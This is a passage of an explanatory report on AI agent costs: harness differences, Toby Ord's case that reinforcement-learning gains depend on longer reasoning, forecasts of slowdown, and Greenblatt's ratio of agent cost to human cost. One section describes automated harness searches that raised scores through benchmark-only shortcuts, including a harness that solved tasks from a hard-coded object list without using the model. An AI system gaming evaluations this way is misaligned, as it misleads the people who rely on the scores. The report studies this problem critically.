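Gundlach and colleagues give several caveats. Their results depend on using one general-purpose harness as the baseline, and the specialised harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. The data cannot show how much each component contributes or how harnesses have improved over time. The hundredfold figure is an extreme case. It comes from comparing the best results in each harness at different prices, so two results with equal accuracy may come from different models.

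Comparing costs at equal accuracy can also make a difference in scores look very large. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points, a harness that scores 20 points higher than another at the same cost can match the other's accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. The 20-point gain and the hundredfold saving are two measures of the same difference.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in scores. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap approached statistical significance. But with one model, the number of tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold, from 28,000 in Goose to 1.15 million in OpenCode.

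Much of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure is only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for an agent that re-reads its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev note that Goose reports only a combined total for input and output, but they consider the ratio robust. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and the third harness, OpenHands-SDK, and those two differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

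Liu and Han ran a better-controlled test of seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure chance variation. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed whether the agent succeeded on 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome on 26%. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

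How much the harnesses differed in cost depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in the number of tasks solved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another coding benchmark. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

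METR compared commercial harnesses with its own on longer tasks. It found no significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and METR's ReAct harness for Claude Opus 4.5, or between OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe harness for GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. The commercial harnesses may not have done better because developers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

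### Why some comparisons find large score gaps

The largest score gaps are usually between a harness built for the task and a generic one. Donahue collected 64 pairs of results in which the same model had run in two harnesses. Most came from HAL, so this is largely the same evidence that Gundlach and colleagues used. The median gap was 15.6 percentage points. It was 31 points on a small coding benchmark that compared specialised harnesses with a generic agent, but only 8 points on a web-browsing benchmark where harness designs had become similar. Two other studies, one by Vats and Golev and one by Liu and Han, compared established coding harnesses, all of which had the essential tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The remaining differences between these harnesses affected cost more than scores.

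A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also produce a large gap in scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. Small gaps may be due to chance alone. In another study they cite, scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points, more than many of the gains harness developers advertise.

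The choice of models probably matters too. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that weaker models need more help from a harness. Donahue, however, found no sign that the gap shrank as models improved, at least among those released up to October 2025. That comparison mixed different benchmarks and harnesses, so it can't settle the question.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point to results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code.

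Zhang and colleagues also say that an experiment would count against their view if it varied both models and harnesses on long tasks and found more variation between the models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes close to such a test. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, the harness 0.3%, and the task 32%. These figures cover only a few models and coding harnesses, but they suggest that the large gaps on HAL are not typical of mature products.

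### Whether better harnesses will keep coming

If harness gains come mainly from fixing bad designs, they should slow as the designs improve. This may already have happened in coding. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han likewise found that, with Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code solved about as many of their hardest tasks as the current one.

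Standard benchmarks may miss some improvements to a harness, such as better control over what an agent is allowed to do. But work on a harness does not automatically raise scores, and new features can make every task more expensive.

Automated search could find designs that people have missed. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses, writes new versions and tests them on a set of tasks. The search repeats this loop and keeps the best version. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports one search that used 741 million input tokens, which would cost about $3,700 at $5 per million. Choosing the test tasks more carefully cut the input to 246 million tokens. Even the more expensive search would pay for itself after about 3,700 tasks if the new harness saved $1 on each.

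An automated search can raise a harness's score without making the harness better. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 cases in which such a search had significantly raised scores on the tasks it used. On average, they attributed 54% of the gain to shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark and 14% to extra inference compute. In one case, the search produced a harness for tasks in a simulated household. The harness included a list of where 47 kinds of object were likely to be, and it completed every task in the search set without calling the language model.

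More of the gain on SWE-bench Verified looked real, since Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts there. But two of the five improved harnesses on that benchmark did worse than the originals on new tasks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automated harness redesign with spending the same budget on extra attempts. On command-line tasks, a single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68% of the time, automated redesign scored 67%, and five parallel attempts, with the model choosing the best, scored 72%. The redesigned harnesses also carried over poorly to new tasks, which reduces the long-run benefit of being able to reuse them.

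Redesigning the harness worked better on games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. When Wang and colleagues let agents revise the harness for each game, scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 80% higher than when agents spent the same budget refining their play in a fixed harness. On another set of games, the gain was 11%. *TTHE* (2026) reports that redesign during testing raised one model's accuracy on questions requiring database searches from 32% to 52%, and another's from 28% to 48%. Voting over repeated attempts was less accurate, though the comparison left out some of the cost of redesign. Automated harness search therefore seems most promising where the standard harness fits the task badly.

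### Moving the harness into the model

Developers can also train a model to do what its harness makes it do. Tian and colleagues first used automated search to improve a travel-planning harness, then trained small models on successful runs from it. On new tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 with the original harness and 0.30 with the improved one. After training, it scored 0.29 with the original harness, so training alone gave it nearly all of the improved harness's gain. Training and the improved harness together raised the score to 0.38. Training also gave a 9-billion-parameter model the harness's gain, but adding the improved harness afterward barely raised its score further.

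*Harness-Zero* (2026) applies the same idea to complete harnesses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model trained this way can do better in a generic harness than the untrained model does in the specialised one. The trained model keeps over 80% of the behaviours that previously required the specialised harness.

Training a model to do what its harness used to do turns a cost that recurs with every task into a one-time training cost. The model processes less text at each turn if it no longer needs pages of instructions, and it takes fewer turns if it no longer repeats failed commands.

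But training cannot replace information that the model never receives. On a web-browsing benchmark, Tian and colleagues' improved harness helped because it showed the model the last two pages instead of one, and training on those runs added no further gain. For the same reason, a model still needs a harness to open files, run tests and enforce limits on what it may do.

Researchers disagree about how much of the harness will remain valuable. Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, but did not remove them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, expect basic aids to matter less as models improve, while complex systems of agents could gain more from better models. Gundlach and colleagues think future models may build their own tools as needed, but consider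 it more likely that harnesses will remain important or become more so. These views are compatible if models take over today's harness functions while developers find new ones, such as coordinating large teams of agents. The new functions may well use more inference compute than the ones they replace.

Some developers improve the model and harness together. *WHALE* (2026) combines automated search over harness code with training the model's parameters, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model both to solve tasks and to edit its harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and then adapt Claude Code to Claude's strengths, a process that outside developers could not easily copy. Donahue found that three Claude models scored 18 to 36 points higher on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code than in another harness.

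That advantage has not appeared consistently elsewhere. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code on the hardest tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger set was not significant. Joint training can also make a model dependent on its harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. So a buyer who switches to a cheaper harness could lose more in accuracy than the saved tokens are worth.

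## The case that progress is bought with spending that cannot keep rising

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who proposed the half-life model of long tasks, argues that most of the gains from reasoning models come from using more tokens. He made much of this case in a November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* In his account, the scaling-up of pre-training stalled around 2024, and reinforcement learning (RL) became the main source of progress. He argues that RL raises scores mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer output, and that it will soon be too expensive to scale up much further. Longer reasoning would then be the main way to turn more compute into better results, and users would pay for the extra compute each time they use a model.

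### Splitting a reasoning model's gain in two

A reasoning model has been through RL training, and it also writes far more than the model it started from. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of the longer output, Ord used data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg collected for Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. He looked at Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he assumed was built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

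Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis. The reasoning model's scores at different lengths fell close to a straight line, and the older model scored slightly below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, comes with longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
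|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required about 30 times as many tokens, and the 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond required more than ten times as many.

Ho and Berg had estimated that about half of the improvement came from RL and half from extra reasoning tokens. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off, but noted that the newer model still wrote about twice as much. This difference matters because, on Ord's line for MATH level 5, doubling the output adds nearly 6 points, about as much as the entire gain at equal length.

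Ord's split is based on one pair of models from one company. If he chose the wrong starting model, the gain from RL is probably smaller than he estimated, because some of it would come from a better base model. He also fitted an S-shaped curve, since a straight line would eventually pass 100%, and still found that the gain at equal length was well below the gain from longer reasoning.

Ord's split shows how much of the improvement users have to pay for on every use, rather than how much would have happened without RL. The older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, in which case RL was necessary for almost all of the 34 points on MATH level 5. Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning useful.

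### The o1 charts and the 10,000-fold estimate

Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024 to estimate what further RL would bring. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plots it against RL training compute and the other against inference compute. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but each seems to cover a hundredfold range.

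With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL training, it rose from about 33% to about 66%. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so the slopes are:

inference: 60 points / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase

RL training: 33 points / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes four factors of ten, or 10,000 times more RL compute. More generally,

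RL increase needed = (inference increase with the same effect)²

By this rule, ten times more RL training is worth about as much as three times more inference.

Small errors in reading the charts change the answer a lot. A slope of 16.5 points gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000, and a slope of 20 gives 1,000.

Ord checked his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in RL. New models usually include other improvements,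 so these comparisons may overstate RL's contribution.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain questioned the estimate because the o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. The missing numbers matter less than he suggests, because Ord's paper includes a later OpenAI version of the charts with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. But all the training curves come from one company, two early models and one kind of maths test.

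Denain also argued that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. He cited a study in which one method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, though at far smaller scales. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would match inference on these charts, and the 10,000-fold estimate would fall to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training bill. Denain thinks much of the effort since then has gone into extending RL beyond maths and coding, which a chart of AIME scores would not show.

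RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Denain gives many of METR's tasks as examples. Ord's rule doesn't apply to these tasks, because extra inference can't replace the RL training. But Denain agrees with Ord that models usually need longer output to do them, and that for tasks a model can already do with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. Better RL would therefore extend what models can do without removing the cost of each use.

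### Why RL was cheap and may not stay cheap

RL scales poorly in Ord's analysis, but it was good value at first because developers were spending so little on it. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and increases RL compute tenfold at each step. By Ord's rule, each step is worth about as much as tripling the number of reasoning tokens.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total over the previous row |
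|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have been like the step from the first row to the second. That would have added about 9% to the cost of training, while tripling the tokens would have tripled the cost of every use. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point.

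Ord also estimated how much RL would have to increase to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on its own. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord relied on work by Jones (2021), who studied board games, and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) for an estimate that the same gain requires about 1,000 times more inference. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the original. The millionfold figure combines several rough estimates and assumes that RL methods don't improve, so it is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one.

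Ord later softened his conclusion. In the October 2025 version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL. A month later he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He also suggested in October that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and in November he changed this to "may be losing". He has since said the original wording was stronger than he intended.

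### Why more customers don't solve the problem

A company can spread the cost of a training run over more customers, but it pays for inference on every request. Suppose it spends 20 cents of inference on each request and charges 30 cents. If it uses 100 times as much inference to get better answers, each request costs $20. At the old price the company loses $19.70 per request, and ten times as many customers would mean ten times the loss. To keep the same margin, it has to charge 100 times as much or wait for inference to get cheaper.

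Ord doubts that most buyers will pay 100 times more per request. He therefore expects developers will be able to use ten times more inference per request only once the cost per token has fallen by 90%. Earlier increases in training compute could pay for themselves by attracting more customers. He expects this to stop working soon for most users and somewhat later for specialists. If models need another hundredfold increase in inference, Ord thinks the effect would be limited, but a thousandfold or millionfold increase would be a much bigger problem.

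The argument assumes that the value of an answer rises more slowly than its cost. Ben West challenged Ord on this point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion that Ord held with readers that February. West cited two OpenAI graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. OpenAI presented this as a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute.

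Ord was willing to believe the numbers but doubted the explanation. According to well-known scaling laws, halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times more compute. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if revenue nonetheless rose in exact proportion to compute, especially while developers were moving from pre-training to RL and inference. He considered it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. In that case, spending ten times more on compute would not bring in ten times the revenue.

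West also pointed out that if a task's value is proportional to the time it takes a person, a model whose costs more than double when the task length doubles becomes a worse deal. West thought this assumption was too simple, since being able to finish a whole project may be worth more than the hours it saves. The argument from recurring costs depends heavily on how much more buyers pay for longer tasks, and neither of them had data on that.

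Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals cover training and serving a growing number of customers, so they don't show how much the cost of a single task has risen. But three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for much longer than that, regardless of the results.

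Capabilities could still improve after spending levels off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post by one of Ord's readers, estimates that better algorithms and hardware increase effective compute about fourfold a year, without any rise in investment as a share of the economy. The post also notes that someone could have made the same argument for a slowdown in 2023, when gains from pre-training were slowing, and would have failed to anticipate reasoning models. Ord accepts that new ways to use compute may appear, and he doesn't expect developers to stop scaling any of the existing ones. He predicts that compute scaling, which has driven much of AI progress since 2020, will become about half as important.

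### Whether pre-training really stalled

In newer data, the first step of Ord's argument fits OpenAI's models up to 2025 but not since. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through RL. In November 2026 OpenAI released this measure for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

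Some of the change may be a one-time recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once, starting with a model from around March 2026. Other developers may never have stalled. The chart in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows Anthropic's loss falling over time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

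Progress from pre-training would weaken Ord's case, because developers pay for pre-training only once, although a larger model also costs more per token to run. In the February discussion, Ord said that developers had turned to RL and inference because these were cheap to scale at first, and that they would probably go back to a mixture of pre-training, RL and inference.

Other findings support Ord's view of where recent gains came from. The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss did not produce a matching jump in broad capability indices from Epoch AI and METR. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress on this can raise benchmark scores even if loss barely changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote that large-scale RL had greatly increased capabilities with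 almost no change in loss. Both remarks fit his claim that RL works largely by making longer output useful, but neither shows how much of the gain users have to pay for.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several writers have predicted when progress would slow. One of the earliest forecasts was Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025. OpenAI had just increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Josh You estimated that at that pace, RL compute would catch up with total training compute perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

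Josh You had little data to work with. The best public figures were for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that performed about as well as o1. Its RL training cost about $1 million, or a fifth of the cost of its pre-training. He also acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress, in which case progress could continue.

By November 2026, METR's time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for RL, so outsiders can't tell whether its growth slowed when expected. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, and it is hard to see how any developer could have kept that up for long. If growth in RL compute did fall to about fourfold a year, time horizons depend on RL compute much less than Josh You feared.

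The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* made a more specific prediction. Horizons were then doubling about every 3.5 months, and in the post's slowdown scenario the doubling time would return to its earlier seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, so that slowdown hasn't happened. The post's broader forecast also covered 2027 and could still be right.

Readers of the post thought they already saw a slowdown in the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where growth after o3 seemed to have returned to its earlier pace. But METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, and as of mid-2026 it had seen no evidence of slowing.

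The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set, which is one reason the harder tasks in its November update matter. ErnestScribbler points to another possible error, which the published data can't rule out. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

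Forecasters have also worried about predicting too little progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Public models had reached 27 hours by November, close to her original forecast, though METR measured this on harder tasks.

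Ord's forecast is still mostly untested. In the February discussion, he expected perhaps a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He thought developers could increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. METR's figures show no slowdown so far. But Ord also said that time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, which would not be visible in a chart without costs. A fair test would therefore have to measure whether horizons are still rising at a fixed cost per task.

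He also warned that benchmarks overstate progress in the reasoning era, because RL works best on tasks that a program can grade. Naam found some support for this in OpenAI's internal figures. Between June and October 2026, the length of real work tasks that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR review found the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,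 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation that November in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got its large gain from RL a year after OpenAI did. If that is right, Anthropic's current pace depends on the kind of cheap early scaling that Ord expects to run out. If METR is right, AI systems are helping to find improvements faster, and progress could continue even as extra compute yields smaller gains.

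## The case that agents spend more because their tasks are longer

Agents may be spending more on each task because the tasks have become larger, just as a person would charge more for a week's work than for an hour's. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes this from agents spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. He suspects that most progress during 2025 did not depend on this second kind of increase.

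The distinction rests on the cost ratio, which is what the AI spends on a task divided by what a skilled human would cost for the same task:

AI cost per task = cost ratio × human hourly rate × task length in human hours

If the cost ratio is 5%, it can rise 20-fold before the AI costs as much as the person, and few buyers would pay much more than that. Longer tasks don't use up this margin, because they also cost more when a person does them. Greenblatt therefore uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from a higher cost ratio.

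This example uses invented numbers. A human charges $100 an hour, and today's model can do two-hour tasks for $10 each. In both scenarios, each new generation of models costs ten times as much per task as the last.

| | Task length | AI cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 hours | $10 | $200 | 5% |
| Larger tasks, next generation | 20 hours | $100 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Larger tasks, generation after | 200 hours | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
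| Rising ratio, next generation | 4 hours | $100 | $400 | 25% |
| Rising ratio, generation after | 8 hours | $1,000 | $800 | 125% |

The agent's cost grows a hundredfold in both cases. If the increase comes from larger tasks, the agent is still 20 times cheaper than a person afterward, and a buyer with a big enough project has no reason to refuse the next increase. But if the agent's cost has risen relative to a person's for the same work, it already costs more than the person it would replace.

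Real releases probably combine the two. If spending rises tenfold while tasks become four times as long, the cost ratio rises 2.5-fold. A commenter on Greenblatt's post on Redwood Research's site suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the cost per task doubled every three months, the ratio would double about every 18 months and take about six and a half years to go from 5% to 100%. This comparison requires the cost of tasks as long as the horizon, because an average over a whole benchmark depends on how many short tasks it contains.

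### Budget against time horizon

Greenblatt pictures a chart of time horizon against budget per task, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Human performance is a straight line by definition, since paying for twice as many hours buys a task that is twice as long. He expects an AI model's curve to start roughly parallel to the human line, so that doubling the budget doubles the task length and the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. After that the curve levels off, and each further gain takes more and more compute. Better models do the same work for somewhat less money, and the parallel part of their curve extends to longer tasks.

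The levelling-off may be gradual. For work that is easy to check, such as formal proofs, Greenblatt thinks there may be a wide range in which doubling the horizon takes, say, eight times more compute. Each doubling would then quadruple the agent's cost relative to a human's. An agent that started at 5% of the human cost would reach 100% once its horizon had grown about four and a half times.

This gives Greenblatt a way to classify new models. If a model has a longer horizon at the same low cost ratio, developers could repeat the gain without bringing AI any closer to the price of human work. If it does better only at a much higher cost relative to a human's, the gain comes from inference scaling. He cites the gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely example, because some of the key advances were probably ways to use much more compute productively.

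All of Greenblatt's charts use made-up data. Ord, replying the same day, compared them with real curves from METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The early parts of the real curves looked even better than Greenblatt had assumed. Judging by eye, Ord thought some horizons grew as the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by 32. But the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Even where a newer model was better throughout, its curve sometimes levelled off at a higher cost per hour of human work.

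Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how agents perform when they are cut off early. They don't show the best an agent could do on a small budget, because an agent with plenty left to spend may leave an essential step until late in the run. Ord accepted this. The cutoffs may also explain the suspiciously steep early stretches of the curves, since an agent stopped just before finishing gets no credit. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of AI ability, recommends telling both agents and humans their budget in advance, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

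### How many tokens a longer task needs

The best data on the first stretch come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, researchers looked at 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of their own cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. For each task, they took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it and compared that number with how long the task takes a skilled human. The two rose together, roughly as a power law:

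tokens needed = a × (human time)^b

AISI puts the exponent b at about 0.7 to 1.0, and either end of that range would support Greenblatt. If b is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so the cost ratio stays the same if token prices do. If b is 0.7, the task needs only about five times as many tokens, and the ratio halves.

But AISI also gives round figures that imply a much steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Going from a minute to an hour makes the task 60 times longer and multiplies the tokens by about 1,000. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week multiplies them by 1,000 again. The exponents would then be

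minute to hour: log(1,000) / log(60) ≈ 1.7

hour to week: log(1,000) / log(40) ≈ 1.9

AISI doesn't write out the formula, so the exponent could conceivably apply to tokens instead of human time. Tokens would then rise as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the round figures but still too low to match them. This reading is also less natural, because AISI plots tokens against human time and describes the compute needed as proportional to human time.

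The table shows how much this matters. It assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, a human who charges $100 an hour, and 2 million tokens for an hour-long task. The last column uses 2,000 tokens for a minute and 2 billion for a week, then extends that trend to four weeks.

| Task length | Human cost | AI cost if b = 1 | AI cost from the round figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.67 | $0.03 (2%) | $0.002 (0.1%) |
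| 1 hour | $100 | $2 (2%) | $2 (2%) |
| 1 week | $4,000 | $80 (2%) | $2,000 (50%) |
| 4 weeks | $16,000 | $320 (2%) | $27,000 (170%) |

If b is 1, agents can take on ever longer tasks without reducing the margin. But if the round figures are right, longer tasks raise the cost ratio, and Greenblatt's distinction is no longer very reassuring.

The fitted exponent probably deserves more weight, because it summarises 289 tasks, while the round figures are only orders of magnitude. But rounding can't explain the whole difference, since the exponent would still be about 1.6 if a minute-long task took 9,000 tokens and a week-long task took 2 billion. AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, fit the lower exponent better. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which implies an exponent of about 0.9 if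 an hour-long task takes 2 million. Under the steeper trend, it would take more than 500 million tokens.

Both slopes are plausible. Agents re-read their history on each turn, so b could approach 2 if the number of turns grows in proportion to task length. Compaction brings b back towards 1, and caching may make the bill rise less steeply than the token count.

AISI's estimate could be too low or too high. Errors in the human times would flatten the fitted line, and the data leave out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, which may be the most expensive ones. But more models can solve the short tasks, so those tasks have more chances of an unusually cheap success, which makes the line look steeper.

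A buyer should also expect to pay for more than the fewest tokens needed for a success, because failed attempts cost money too. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but around 2 million for Kimi-K2.

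AISI's finding also suggests that log-linear benchmark curves could arise because each tenfold increase in budget lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. If the groups are one-hour, ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks that need 2 million, 20 million and 200 million tokens, the curve looks like sharply diminishing returns, but all three groups need 2 million tokens per hour of task length, so their cost ratio is the same.

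In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that successful runs on the same task needed similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. Each task in their two sets of agent tests therefore had a fairly narrow range of budgets in which success became likely. Whether the cost ratio stays constant still depends on how those budgets compare with the time people need for the same tasks.

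### Human time as a measure of task size

The time a task takes a human predicts an agent's token use much better across a wide range of task lengths than for any one task. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a developer. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between these estimates and the tokens agents used, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Most of these tasks are short, and the times are estimates, so the weak correlation is compatible with AISI's trend over a much wider range of task lengths.

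Some tasks are hard for people and easy for AI, and others are the reverse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that 44% of human teams and about 92% of agents solved one logic challenge. Agents did worse than people at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which was also among the categories where they used the most time and tokens. A single cost ratio for cybersecurity would average over both kinds of task.

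Other measures of task size have had mixed success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solving planning puzzles used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest solution, at every solution length, until it failed outright. This resembles Greenblatt's first stretch, but with task size measured in steps instead of human time. But *LLM Complexity* (2026), which tested five models on twelve computing problems, found little relation between token use and how fast the worst-case running time of the best-known algorithms grows. The number of steps may predict token use within one kind of puzzle without helping to compare different kinds of work.

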